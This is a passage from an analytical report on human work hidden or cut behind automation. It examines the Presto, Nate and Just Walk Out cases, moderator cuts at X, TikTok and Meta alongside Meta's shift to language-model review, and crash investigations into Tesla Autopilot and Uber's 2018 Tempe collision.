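Presto's executives knew how much the company relied on human agents. In January 2022 one told another that accuracy was not a major concern with humans in the loop. A year later an executive objected that Presto was advertising its accuracy to investors while the AI did "NONE of the work". This was an exaggeration, because the software did transcribe the orders. Presto began to disclose the agents' role in October 2023, after learning of the SEC's investigation. In November it said that agents were involved in over 70% of orders,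 and in December it explained that this figure applied only to its few pilot locations. At almost all other locations using Presto's own software, agents were involved in every order.

Presto was also a customer in this market. Until September 2022, all the units it had installed ran on software from a supplier, Hi Auto. Presto's executives knew that people supported Hi Auto's system to some extent, but the SEC found that they did not understand in detail how much. A restaurant chain buying from Presto would have been one step further from the human work, because it would have seen a supplier's fee while Presto paid the agents it had hired and trained. The SEC did not publish how much Presto paid them or where the cost appeared in Presto's accounts.

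The SEC ordered Presto to stop violating the disclosure rules. It considered the company's financial condition and imposed no civil penalty, as noted in The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability. By then Presto had sold its assets. Mira (2025) reported in *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix* that a group led by the investment firm Remus Capital bought them in December 2024, invested $18 million and kept the team and the product.

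### Nate: an automation rate of "essentially zero"

Albert Saniger founded Nate, a shopping app that was supposed to complete a purchase on any retailer's website after a single tap. He told investors that AI chose the size, filled in the address and paid. In February 2020 an employee of a venture capital fund asked him how often a person had to get involved. He said the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on the sites that mattered most to Nate's customers.

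In a civil complaint filed in April 2025, the SEC (2025) alleges that people were completing virtually all orders by hand when Saniger wrote this. In June 2021, the month Nate closed a funding round of about $34 million, an employee confirmed to him that the automation rate was "essentially zero". The SEC also alleges that engineers stood by during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through, and that they had a list of investors whose later orders needed prompt attention. From autumn 2021, simple bots completed a significant portion of orders, but each worked only on the websites Nate had trained it for.

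Criminal charges came in the same month as the complaint. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes hundreds of contractors, known as "purchasing assistants", in a Philippine call centre. It alleges that Nate tracked its automation rate on an internal dashboard and that Saniger restricted access to it, telling staff that the figures were a trade secret. If so, the company had the figure required for a realistic staffing budget, but most of its employees could not see it.

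Neither the SEC nor the prosecutors say what the contractors cost or how Nate recorded their pay. The SEC does explain that the difference between contractors and software mattered because investors wanted to know how well the technology would scale. If a contractor earning $5 an hour takes six minutes over an order, each order costs 50 cents in labour, and ten times as many orders cost ten times as much. Working software would handle the extra orders for very little, so investors would pay far more for a company that had it.

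Nate closed in January 2023, after a news report cast doubt on its technology and the company failed to raise more money. Its investors lost tens of millions of dollars. The SEC is seeking repayment, penalties and a ban on Saniger serving as a company director or officer. In the criminal case, he faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud. *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (MLex, 2025) reports that he denied the charges in December 2025 and that a $250,000 bond allows him to live in Spain. This account of Nate therefore consists largely of allegations.

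### Amazon's Just Walk Out

Amazon's Just Walk Out system lets people leave a shop without stopping to pay. Cameras and weight sensors track what each shopper takes from the shelves, and Amazon charges the shopper afterwards. The technology news site The Information reported in May 2023 that the team behind the system had struggled to control costs and to sell it to other large retailers. It later reported that more than 1,000 people in India were working on the system in mid-2022. They labelled images and videos to train it and double-checked some transactions.

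Hardly anyone noticed until April 2024, when Amazon withdrew the system from most of its Amazon Fresh grocery stores and the detail about India went viral. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarised the earlier reporting that in mid-2022 the system needed about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales, against a target of 20 to 50. The article discloses that DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board. The figure may overstate the share of sales that people checked, since one large basket could need several reviews.

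Amazon (2024) denied that Just Walk Out relied on people watching remotely. It said that its staff labelled and annotated shopping data, and that algorithms produced the receipts without anyone watching live video. Amazon had separately acknowledged to The Information that staff validated some transactions, but it disputed the headcount and said the share of sales needing review had since declined.

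Amazon's denial is compatible with the figure of 700, because a person can check a recorded sale after an algorithm has drafted the receipt, without having watched the shopper live. Amazon's account does contradict the popular version of the story, in which people in India followed shoppers on camera and wrote out their bills. No court or regulator has settled the remaining disagreement.

Outsiders can't see what these reviews cost. Amazon doesn't disclose financial data for its Fresh and Go stores, as Parrish (2026) notes in *Amazon Fresh grocery stores closing, including 2 on LI*, let alone for the people checking their sales. It is also unclear whether reviewers were the main expense. An Amazon executive told Fortune (2024) that the smart shopping carts replacing Just Walk Out would always be cheaper, because their cost depends on the number of shoppers, whereas the cost of Just Walk Out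 depends on the floor area it covers. That explanation fits the cost of cameras and sensors, but the cost of reviewing would rise with the number of sales.

In January 2026 Amazon announced that it would close all its Fresh and Go stores, after failing to find what it called the right economic model for expanding them. But Amazon says Just Walk Out now operates in more than 360 locations belonging to other businesses, up from about 140 in 2024. This growth is consistent with Amazon's statement that sales need less review than before, but also with Amazon continuing to pay the reviewers.

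### Deception, undercount and transition

In all three cases, people did far more than the stated or planned figure allowed for.

| Per 1,000 transactions | Human involvement stated or planned | Human involvement reported |
|---|---|---|
| Presto's own software | Fewer than 50, counting only restaurant staff | 1,000, and about 700 at pilot sites |
| Nate, early 2020 | 30 to 70 | Virtually all (alleged) |
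| Just Walk Out, mid-2022 | 20 to 50 (target) | About 700 reviews |

A gap of this kind can have different causes. Managers may deceive investors by giving them a lower figure than the one they know to be true, which can be proved by comparing internal messages with public statements. Managers may also undercount honestly and believe their own low figure. Showing this would require an early budget that funded fewer people than the service turned out to need. Or managers may plan a transition, knowing that people will do most of the work at first and expecting the software to learn from those people and gradually replace them.

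Nate is a case of deception if the allegations are true. Presto is harder to classify. It misled investors, but the SEC relied partly on a provision that requires only negligence, so the settlement does not establish that the company intended to defraud anyone. Presto had also planned from the start to use human agents and was reducing its reliance on them, with a pilot version that needed them less often. If it had told investors this, there would have been little to object to.

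Just Walk Out looks most like a transition to automation that ran late. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, Amazon could not improve the system as quickly as it had expected. That may have involved an undercount, but missing a target does not show that the budget was too small. Amazon may have fully funded its reviewers while hoping to need fewer of them.

Presto concealed its agents from investors but still had to recruit, train and pay them, so its internal budget presumably included them. An oversight budget is at more risk during a transition to automation, because the plan sets a date by which the workers should no longer be needed. Suppose each review of a sale takes four minutes. A million sales a year would then require about two full-time reviewers at the target of 50 reviews per 1,000 sales, but about 27 at 700 per 1,000. If the finance department funds next year's team according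 to the target and the software is late, 25 of the 27 posts will be unfunded.

A transition also makes it harder to separate building a system from running it. A worker in India who labelled a video clip in the morning and validated a sale in the afternoon was helping first to develop Just Walk Out and then to operate it. FASB has no specific guidance on AI training costs, so companies have some discretion in accounting for work like hers. There is no evidence of how Amazon or Presto used that discretion.

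### Why these cases came to light

None of these companies volunteered its figures. Presto explained its use of agents after the SEC had begun investigating, Nate's troubles became public through a news report, and Amazon's numbers came from a journalist's reporting. Cases found this way can't show how common hidden work is. The public would know of five automated services that depended mostly on hidden workers if there were 50 and one in ten came to light, or if there were 500 and one in a hundred did.

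The cases that become public also tend to be extreme. Journalists are more likely to report that people handle 70% of transactions than that they handle 4%, which may be closer to the usual share. Lawsuits are more likely after a failure, because investors who have made money seldom ask how the product worked. The SEC's job is to protect investors, so its files describe many misled shareholders but would include few wrongly charged customers.

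The number of "AI washing" cases, the lawyers' term for exaggerated claims about AI, can't be used to estimate the amount of hidden work, because not all of them involve hidden workers. The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes a case against Kubient, an advertising company that boasted of how much fraud its AI had detected when, according to the SEC, it had analysed no actual data. Its former chief executive went to prison. The false claim was about the software's results, and no hidden workforce was doing the job.

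### How far this evidence reaches

Gray and Suri's fieldwork and the Just Walk Out figures support the claim that human work remains after automation. The fraud cases are weaker evidence for it than they seem. For most of its existence, Nate had hardly any automation for its contractors to check. Presto's agents reviewed and corrected orders, but they also entered them, which the software was supposed to do. Much of this labor is at most what this report calls residual work, and only part of it is oversight.

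Only one figure, the gap between Amazon's target for reviews and its actual reviews, suggests that budgets left the work out. There is no direct evidence that accounting caused any cuts. The Presto and Nate cases show that a company can gain by presenting wages as software, but both companies kept their workers and hid them, whereas the accounting argument predicts that the companies would have dismissed them.

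The record contains almost nothing about safety. The known losses fell on investors, and customers mostly got their burgers and trainers, quite possibly because people were checking. Verdict Foodservice describes a later Presto feature, Pure AI, that works without the off-site agents and hands an order to restaurant staff only when the software determines that it cannot process it. An order that the software mishears without detecting a problem would therefore go straight to the kitchen, and the labour for difficult orders would move from Presto's payroll to the restaurant's. Comparing wrong orders before and after the change, and counting the minutes that restaurant staff now spend on the orders handed to them, would show whether removing the agents made the service worse.

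## Staffing figures from social media companies that cut moderators

Large social media companies disclose more about their staffing than Presto and Nate, which hid their workers, or Amazon, which disputed a journalist's count of the people behind Just Walk Out. EU law requires them to publish how many content moderators they have. Moderators find and remove posts that break the law or a platform's rules. In 2023, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, made X (formerly Twitter) give moderation staffing figures from before and after a large cut.

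### Filters, contractors and employees

Software checks posts first. It may look for banned words, compare a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images, or use a trained model to estimate whether a new post breaks a rule. It removes clear violations by itself. Doubtful posts, and many that users report, go into a queue for human reviewers.

Contractors may do most of this reviewing. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024), a summary of X's answers, shows that Twitter had 2,613 contract moderators and 107 on staff the day before Elon Musk's takeover in October 2022. Employees also write the rules, build the filters and handle some of the most serious cases. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) quotes a union's list of the jobs at risk when TikTok planned cuts in Dublin, which includes people who write the rules, experts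 on particular countries and languages, and specialists in child sexual abuse, violent extremism and self-harm.

Some of the work left to moderators is oversight, such as restoring a post that the filter wrongly removed. Staffing figures combine this with the rest of their work.

A platform that dismisses its own reviewers has to consult them, pay them severance and record the cost. If it outsources the work, it can end the supplier's contract and stop paying the fee, leaving the supplier to deal with the workers. The platform may still owe an exit payment, depending on the contract, but its own headcount doesn't change.

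Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has used such suppliers on several continents. Its longtime partner in Kenya was Sama, which critics called a sweatshop because of how it treated its low-paid moderators. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, describes the arrangement as an attempt to cut costs.

The Canadian firm Telus had moderated content for Meta in Barcelona since 2018, in Spanish, Catalan, French, Dutch, Hebrew and Portuguese. Meta ended the contract, and in 2025 Telus laid off 2,062 people under a package agreed with the main unions. A smaller union, FIST, sued both companies. According to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026), FIST alleges that the layoffs were retaliation, because more than half of the workers had begun legal action over pay that varied with their working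 language. Some had also sued over the psychological effects of violent content. Lawyers for Meta and Telus told the court in September 2026 that the layoffs were for economic reasons, and Meta's lawyer called the relationship between the companies "purely commercial". The court has not announced a decision yet.

Telus can truthfully attribute the layoffs to the lost contract, but that doesn't explain why Meta ended it. Meta may have wanted to save money, use more AI or move the work elsewhere. The number of layoffs also doesn't show how much reviewing stopped, since another supplier may have taken over the queue.

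### X before and after the takeover

X's answers to eSafety are the best before-and-after record of a large cut because they include both staff numbers and response times. The staff numbers below are for 27 October 2022 and 31 May 2023. The response times are medians for reports of hateful conduct in the nine months before the takeover and the seven months after it.

| | Before | After | Change |
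|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Employed moderators | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Contract moderators | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Response to a reported post | 10 hours | 12 hours | +20% |
| Response to a reported direct message | 16 hours | 28 hours | +75% |

X cut its employed moderators much more deeply than its contractors, so contractors do not always go first, even though their contracts are easy to end. The two groups together shrank by only 13%. X lost four-fifths of the engineers, and their absence may have contributed as much to the slowdown as the loss of reviewers did. Direct messages were especially exposed because X had no automated tool for finding hateful ones and relied entirely on users' reports.

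Reports of hateful conduct also became more frequent. X counted about 865,000 before the takeover and 830,000 in the shorter period after it, or roughly 3,100 a day and then 3,800. eSafety presents these figures as Australian. If reports rose at the same rate worldwide, each moderator had about 42% more to handle, and more than half of that increase came from the rise in reports rather than the staff cuts.

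In the same months, X also reinstated 6,103 banned accounts, including 194 suspended for hateful conduct, and gave none of them extra scrutiny. eSafety takes the 6,103 figure to cover Australia alone. X disbanded its council of outside safety advisers. It also adopted a policy of making some hateful posts less visible instead of removing them, and reported that a restricted post reached 81% fewer people. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism, found that antisemitic posts in English rose from 6,204 a week to 12,762 after the takeover. Fewer staff, returning users and a new owner with different views on speech could each have contributed to the rise.

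Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety commissioner, argued in eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* that cutting staff while readmitting banned users makes a platform more toxic, and called the combination "a perfect storm". That is plausible, but X's figures cannot separate the effects of the two changes. A comparison with a similar platform that kept its staff over the same months would help.

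Response times also don't show whether the decisions were right. X upheld 0.86% of reports before the takeover and 0.75% after it, a difference eSafety did not consider significant. The data also have flaws. X reported 111 trust and safety staff in the Asia-Pacific region, including contractors, but also 2,014 contract moderators there, so the categories must differ. eSafety found that several of X's original answers were incorrect, incomplete or irrelevant, and formally notified the company that it had broken the law.

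The record supports a modest version of the safety claim, that users waited longer for help after X cut its safety staff, including engineers. It is much weaker evidence about automation, because X dismissed most of the engineers who would have built better filters, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to replace reviewers with software.

### TikTok's cuts and its EU headcount

TikTok's cuts are easier to connect with AI. In August 2025 it announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. Israel puts the number at 300, plus another 300 in the Netherlands and 150 in Germany a few weeks earlier. TikTok had already put about 300 jobs at risk in Dublin that March, reportedly in the unit that handles moderation, according to Eurofound's *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2025), an entry in the EU agency's database of job losses.

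In July 2026 TikTok put another 667 Dublin jobs at risk. Eurofound records that most were in trust and safety. TikTok also planned about 320 new jobs, for a net reduction of about 300, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026). By mid-September the company was planning another round of layoffs, according to The Irish Times' *Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok plans lay-offs* (2026).

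TikTok says it is moving resources from routine frontline tasks to specialised work that requires judgement, according to the trade publication Net Influencer. This could be sensible if the new specialists fix the causes of the filter's errors. But the union's list of threatened jobs also includes specialists. Comparing the 667 old job descriptions with the new ones would show who is right.

Adding up announcements city by city gives a poor estimate of the total, because platforms also move work to cheaper countries. The EU reports give a better one. TikTok had 6,354 people moderating EU content in the first half of 2024, slightly more than in late 2023 (Euronews, 2024). In the first half of 2026 it had 3,738, a fall of 41% in two years (Social Media Today). TikTok continued to gain users over that period and now has 189 million in the EU, or about 50,000 for each moderator.

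After the earlier fall, TikTok's latest count is up 64 from the second half of 2025, but it predates the Dublin cuts of July 2026.

A company can also lose all its moderators for a language while its total barely changes. In 2024 TikTok had six moderators for Estonian, eight for Croatian (who also covered Serbian), and none for Irish or Maltese. If the six Estonian speakers left, the total would fall by 0.1%, but nobody on the staff could reliably judge whether an Estonian post was a threat or a joke.

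### Meta hands reviews to language models

Meta has gone further by replacing reviewers directly with AI. In March 2026 it announced that it would deploy more advanced AI for moderation over several years and rely less on outside suppliers. By June, large language models (the type of AI behind chatbots) were doing about half of the review tasks once done by people, and Meta planned to raise this above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation, adds that the change should save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the reason and points to the quality of the models' decisions.

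The 90% figure refers to tasks, but the headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, applies it to staff, which the article does not support. Like the queries that a chatbot leaves to its support team, the remaining tenth of the tasks would probably be hard and need more than a tenth of the reviewers' time.

Meta's EU moderation staff fell 23%, from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its report on the first half of the year, according to Social Media Today. Reports of terrorism-related content on Instagram rose by almost 38% from the previous half-year, while reports of hate speech on Facebook fell by about 19%. Both changes are weak evidence of the cut's effect, because more reports can result from more harmful posts, more alert users or better detection, and Instagram is growing in the EU while Facebook is not.

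One employee told the Financial Times that the AI models still removed harmless content and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. In November 2026, other employees told the Guardian that they were working in "skeleton teams", that the AI missed nuance, especially outside English, and that users had more trouble getting mistakes corrected.

Two accounts of the Guardian's article differ on how deep these cuts were. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (bdnews24, 2026) reports that layoffs cut some groups by half or two-thirds, while Harrison Dupré reports that some teams have two-thirds or half of their former staff left. The worst-hit teams therefore kept a third of their staff by the first account and half by the second. Neither account gives a figure for Meta's whole moderation workforce.

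bdnews24 also gives a count by Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship. It recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times the earlier rate. The increase fits the employees' complaints about wrongful removals, but a monitoring group can count only the cases it learns of, and it may learn of more as it becomes better known.

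Meta changed its rules as well as its methods. In January 2025 it announced steps to allow more speech, and *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, a Danish report on platform transparency, cites a finding that the volume of moderation on Instagram in the EU fell by 74% during that year. A company that decides to police fewer kinds of post needs fewer people, even if its software does not improve. Some critics would object to Meta's decision to allow more speech, but that decision is not evidence that the company forgot to budget for checking.

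There is some evidence that Meta expected too much from AI in other parts of the company. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) describes a project in which Meta considered shrinking some teams by up to 60%. The planned cut resembled a booked saving, but Meta cancelled a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents fell short. The project was not specifically about moderators.

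### The companies' case for using fewer people

Meta disputes that fewer reviewers means worse moderation. In its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting on violating content and found 10% more actual violations. Meta (2026) reported that in separate early tests, the AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and reduced mistakes by more than 60%. The systems also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught and cut views of ads containing scams and other serious violations by 7%.

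Some of these gains come from abilities that human reviewers lack. A reviewer may see nothing wrong with a login from a new city, a changed password or an edited profile, but software can recognise the combination as a sign of a stolen account. Meta also expects the AI to work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier systems covered about 80 languages. A competent model could be a large improvement for Estonian users of a platform with six moderators who read Estonian.

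Reviewers would benefit from seeing less graphic material. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, said in an interview for *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) that the material she watched included pornography, terrorism, rape, self-harm and the sexual exploitation of children. Meta plans to give AI much of the repetitive reviewing of graphic material. This would reduce the distress that reviewers later suffer, which ordinary oversight budgets often leave out even though they include wages.

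Meta says that it will keep people for the decisions with the most serious consequences, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police, and that experts will continue to design, train and evaluate the systems. WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reports that in 2025 Meta was also using language models to clear posts that almost certainly broke no rule, which left reviewers more time for suspicious ones. Sorting posts by risk in this way can reduce the amount of reviewing and leave users better off.

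These results matter, but an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 90% of posts are in languages where the AI makes 20% fewer mistakes than people, and the other 10% are in languages where it makes 50% more. If people err equally often in both groups, the AI still makes 13% fewer mistakes overall. Meta's figure and its employees' complaints about languages other than English could therefore both be right.

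Publishing the results for each language would show whether they are. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues asked Meta to do something similar by sharing its tests across different cultures and conflict zones. They co-chair the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. They welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and sparing reviewers the worst material, but warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

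Meta trained its models on past decisions by human reviewers. Slang and political symbols change, so the next model will need recent decisions to train on, and with fewer reviewers Meta will have fewer of them. The remaining experts may be able to supply enough, depending on how many Meta keeps and which languages they know.

Appeals are supposed to catch the errors that remain, and Meta cites appeals when it responds to critics. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's tools for reporting illegal content and challenging the company's decisions do not comply with EU law (*Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, by the law firm Slaughter and May). If the finding stands, a low number of successful appeals would be poor evidence that the AI makes few mistakes.

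### Why a removal share does not measure what was missed

TikTok's main statistic is that automated systems account for more than 97% of the videos it removes. It removed over 188 million videos worldwide in the second quarter of 2026. In the EU, its systems made 94.1% of the 104 million removals in the first half of 2026 without human review.

The automated share is the number of automated removals divided by all removals, so it leaves out harmful videos that stay online. Suppose users upload 1,000 harmful videos. The filter removes 679, moderators remove 21 that it missed, and 300 stay up. The automated share is 97%. If the company dismisses every moderator, the filter still removes 679 and the automated share rises to 100%, but the number of harmful videos that stay up rises to 321.

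Software does most of the removing, and no company could hire enough people to take down 188 million videos a quarter by hand. But the remaining 3% is still up to 5.6 million videos, and these may include some of the most harmful, because the filter did not remove them by itself. Removal figures also leave out the time moderators spend on posts they decide to leave up.

TikTok also publishes a measure of wrongful removals. In the second half of 2025, 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the EU were correct, according to Social Media Today. At the same rate, the roughly 98 million automated removals in the following half-year would include about 2.3 million mistakes. The 97.6% figure measures precision, the share of the system's actions that were right. A filter that removed only the most obvious violations could have very high precision and still miss nearly all the others.

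Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives wrongful removals in late 2025 as a share of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram, not as a share of removals, and puts them below 0.1%. Since users produce hundreds of billions of items a quarter, 0.1% could be hundreds of millions. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* shows that the company removes less than 1% of content in total. If it removed 0.9% of content, one removal in ten would be a mistake if wrongful removals were 0.09% of content, and one in a hundred if they were 0.009%. Both error rates fit the published limits. A bug also briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in that quarter, the kind of failure that somebody has to watch for.

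To estimate what its filters miss, a company has to sample what users see and have the sample labelled. Meta calls the resulting estimate prevalence. On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content fell from about 0.2% to 0.15% in late 2025 after Meta adjusted its detection software. On Instagram, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from under 0.07% to at least 0.09%, but the amount of such content may not have changed. Meta attributes the rise to better training for the reviewers who label the samples, which led them to find violations that earlier reviewers had overlooked.

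Meta has also begun to use AI to measure the prevalence of violating posts, so the estimate will be too low if the labelling model misses the same kinds of violations as the model that removes posts.

Having people check the labels need not cost much. If about one view in 1,000 is of content that breaks a rule, a random sample of 100,000 views contains about 100 such views, enough to estimate prevalence to within roughly 20%. Labelling the sample at one minute per view takes about 1,700 hours. Labelling one sample a year in each of the 24 official EU languages would require about 20 full-time reviewers, compared with the 5,900 moderators that Meta still reports for the EU.

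## Accident investigations and company disclosures on driving automation

Officials often investigate fatal crashes but rarely investigate wrongly removed posts. Crash investigators can obtain video, vehicle data and staffing records, then compare what the automation did with what an attentive person could have done. Two US agencies do much of this work. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and can order recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot require them.

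Who pays for oversight depends on the kind of automation:

| Kind of automation | Who supervises | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot | The customer, all the time | Nobody, because the customer works unpaid |
| Test vehicles, such as Uber's in 2018 | Employees in the car | The company |
| Driverless services, such as Waymo's | Off-site staff, when a car requests help | The company |

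A company that sells driver assistance can weaken supervision by spending too little on the features that keep customers' attention on the road, even though it has no supervisors' wages to cut.

### Customers as unpaid supervisors

Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla classifies it as a Level 2 system, meaning the driver must watch constantly and take over when necessary.

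If the owners of two million Teslas each drove 5,000 miles a year on Autopilot at 50 mph, each would supervise it for 100 hours. Together they would do the work of about 96,000 full-time employees, nearly as many people as Tesla employs. Most of these owners would have had to watch the road anyway if they had driven themselves, so this isn't all extra work. But watching a machine drive is different from driving, and Bainbridge explained in 1983 why people are bad at such monitoring.

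NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) closes an investigation of 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. The agency set aside 489 of them because it had too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise irrelevant. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people.

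In 109 of the frontal crashes covered by NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators could determine when the hazard came into view. It was visible for at least five seconds before impact in 59 of them, and for at least ten in 19. A car at 65 mph covers almost 480 feet in five seconds. Among 135 crashes with usable records of the driver's response, 82% of drivers either never braked or braked less than a second before impact.

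These drivers had met Tesla's own criteria for paying attention, so the criteria evidently did not measure attention. NHTSA also criticised how Autopilot responded when drivers tried to help steer. Drivers felt resistance, and then Autosteer switched off, whereas other makers' systems let the driver steer and then resumed. The agency described the result as a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

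In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to improve driver warnings. The following April, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. By then, cars with the fix had been involved in at least 20 crashes, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). With the camera obscured, the agency's testers found no difference in when the warnings started before and after the update.

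Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, also requires constant supervision. In March 2026 NHTSA moved its investigation of the system to the stage that typically precedes a recall and expanded the investigation to about 3.2 million vehicles (Insurance Journal, *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates*, 2026). In the crashes that NHTSA (2026) reviewed, ordinary road conditions had impaired the cameras, and the system either failed to detect this or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Only a driver who was already watching the road might have reacted in time.

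These investigations are good evidence of how unpaid supervision fails, but they don't establish how often it fails or whether Autopilot crashes more often than people do. Tesla mostly receives data on crashes in which an airbag or a similar device fires, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police, so the true crash rate is uncertain. The files also omit the occasions when a customer noticed a mistake and corrected it.

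### Tesla's labelling cuts

Tesla pays data labellers to review clips from its cars. They mark the objects in the clips or check whether Autopilot has identified them correctly, and engineers use the results to train later versions. Bloomberg reported in June 2022 that Tesla had laid off about 200 Autopilot workers, most of them labellers, and closed their office in San Mateo, California.

No public evidence links these layoffs to any crash. NHTSA's analysis covers the periods before and after the layoffs, but it attributes the frontal crashes to weak controls on drivers' attention and does not discuss labelling.

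The agency's two crash counts are not comparable, because it collected the later set through an order that requires companies to report crashes. It analysed 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022, about eight a month, and 510 from the following year, more than 40 a month. Tesla also had labellers in Buffalo, New York, and was automating some of the work, so the amount of checking may have fallen less than the San Mateo headcount. Testing for a link would require Tesla's records of labelling errors and of how well each software version recognised objects before and after the cut.

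### What the Benavides verdict cost Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for an Autopilot crash. Tesla owed about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

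Tesla appealed, and several outside parties filed briefs supporting it in July 2026, while the case was still pending. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) argues that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Florida's attorney general argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. He asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation.

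The verdict matters to oversight budgets because it makes Tesla pay part of the cost of a failure. Tesla would pay a third of the loss if it owed only compensation. With punitive damages, it would pay almost 1.9 times the total compensation, or about 1.3 times under Florida's proposed limit. But few crashes end in a verdict like this one. If one similar crash in ten did, and Tesla paid nothing for the others, it would pay on average about 19% of the losses, or 13% with the limit.

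Slow litigation further weakens the incentive to pay for driver monitoring. More than seven years after the crash, the courts had still not settled what Tesla owed, and a manager who saved money on monitoring in 2018 could have changed jobs several times by then.

### Uber's change from two operators to one

Test vehicles provide a clearer case of a company reducing paid supervision. In September and October 2017, Uber's self-driving division cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

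The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that Uber's test cars used to have two operators. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, ready to take over. The other sat alongside and used a laptop to follow the car's path and tag unusual events for the engineers. Uber then installed a tablet that made tagging simpler and gave both jobs to the driver.

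Uber said the change allowed it to increase the number of test vehicles. The 254 operators it had in Tempe at the time of the crash could crew twice as many cars alone as in pairs. Supervision per car could therefore halve without layoffs, and the cut would not appear in total spending on operators.

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. With each change it ignored her previous positions, so it never correctly predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. To avoid braking hard for false alarms, Uber had programmed a one-second delay in such situations and relied on the operator to act.

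The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before impact, too late to avoid it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably enough to prevent the crash or make it less severe.

The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road, because her phone distracted her, as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors at Uber, all of which it traced to a poor safety culture:

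- inadequate procedures for assessing risk;
- ineffective oversight of the operators;
- inadequate measures against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a system that seldom fails.

Two other factors contributed, namely the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

The NTSB concluded in its findings, though not in this official statement of causes, that removing the second operator took away a layer of protection and made the effects of Uber's weak oversight worse. A second person could have spotted the pedestrian and would have reminded the driver of her duties. The driver might also have been less willing to stream a show with a colleague beside her. The board also identified having to use the tablet while driving as a risk, but the tablet's records show that she wasn't using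 it just before the crash.

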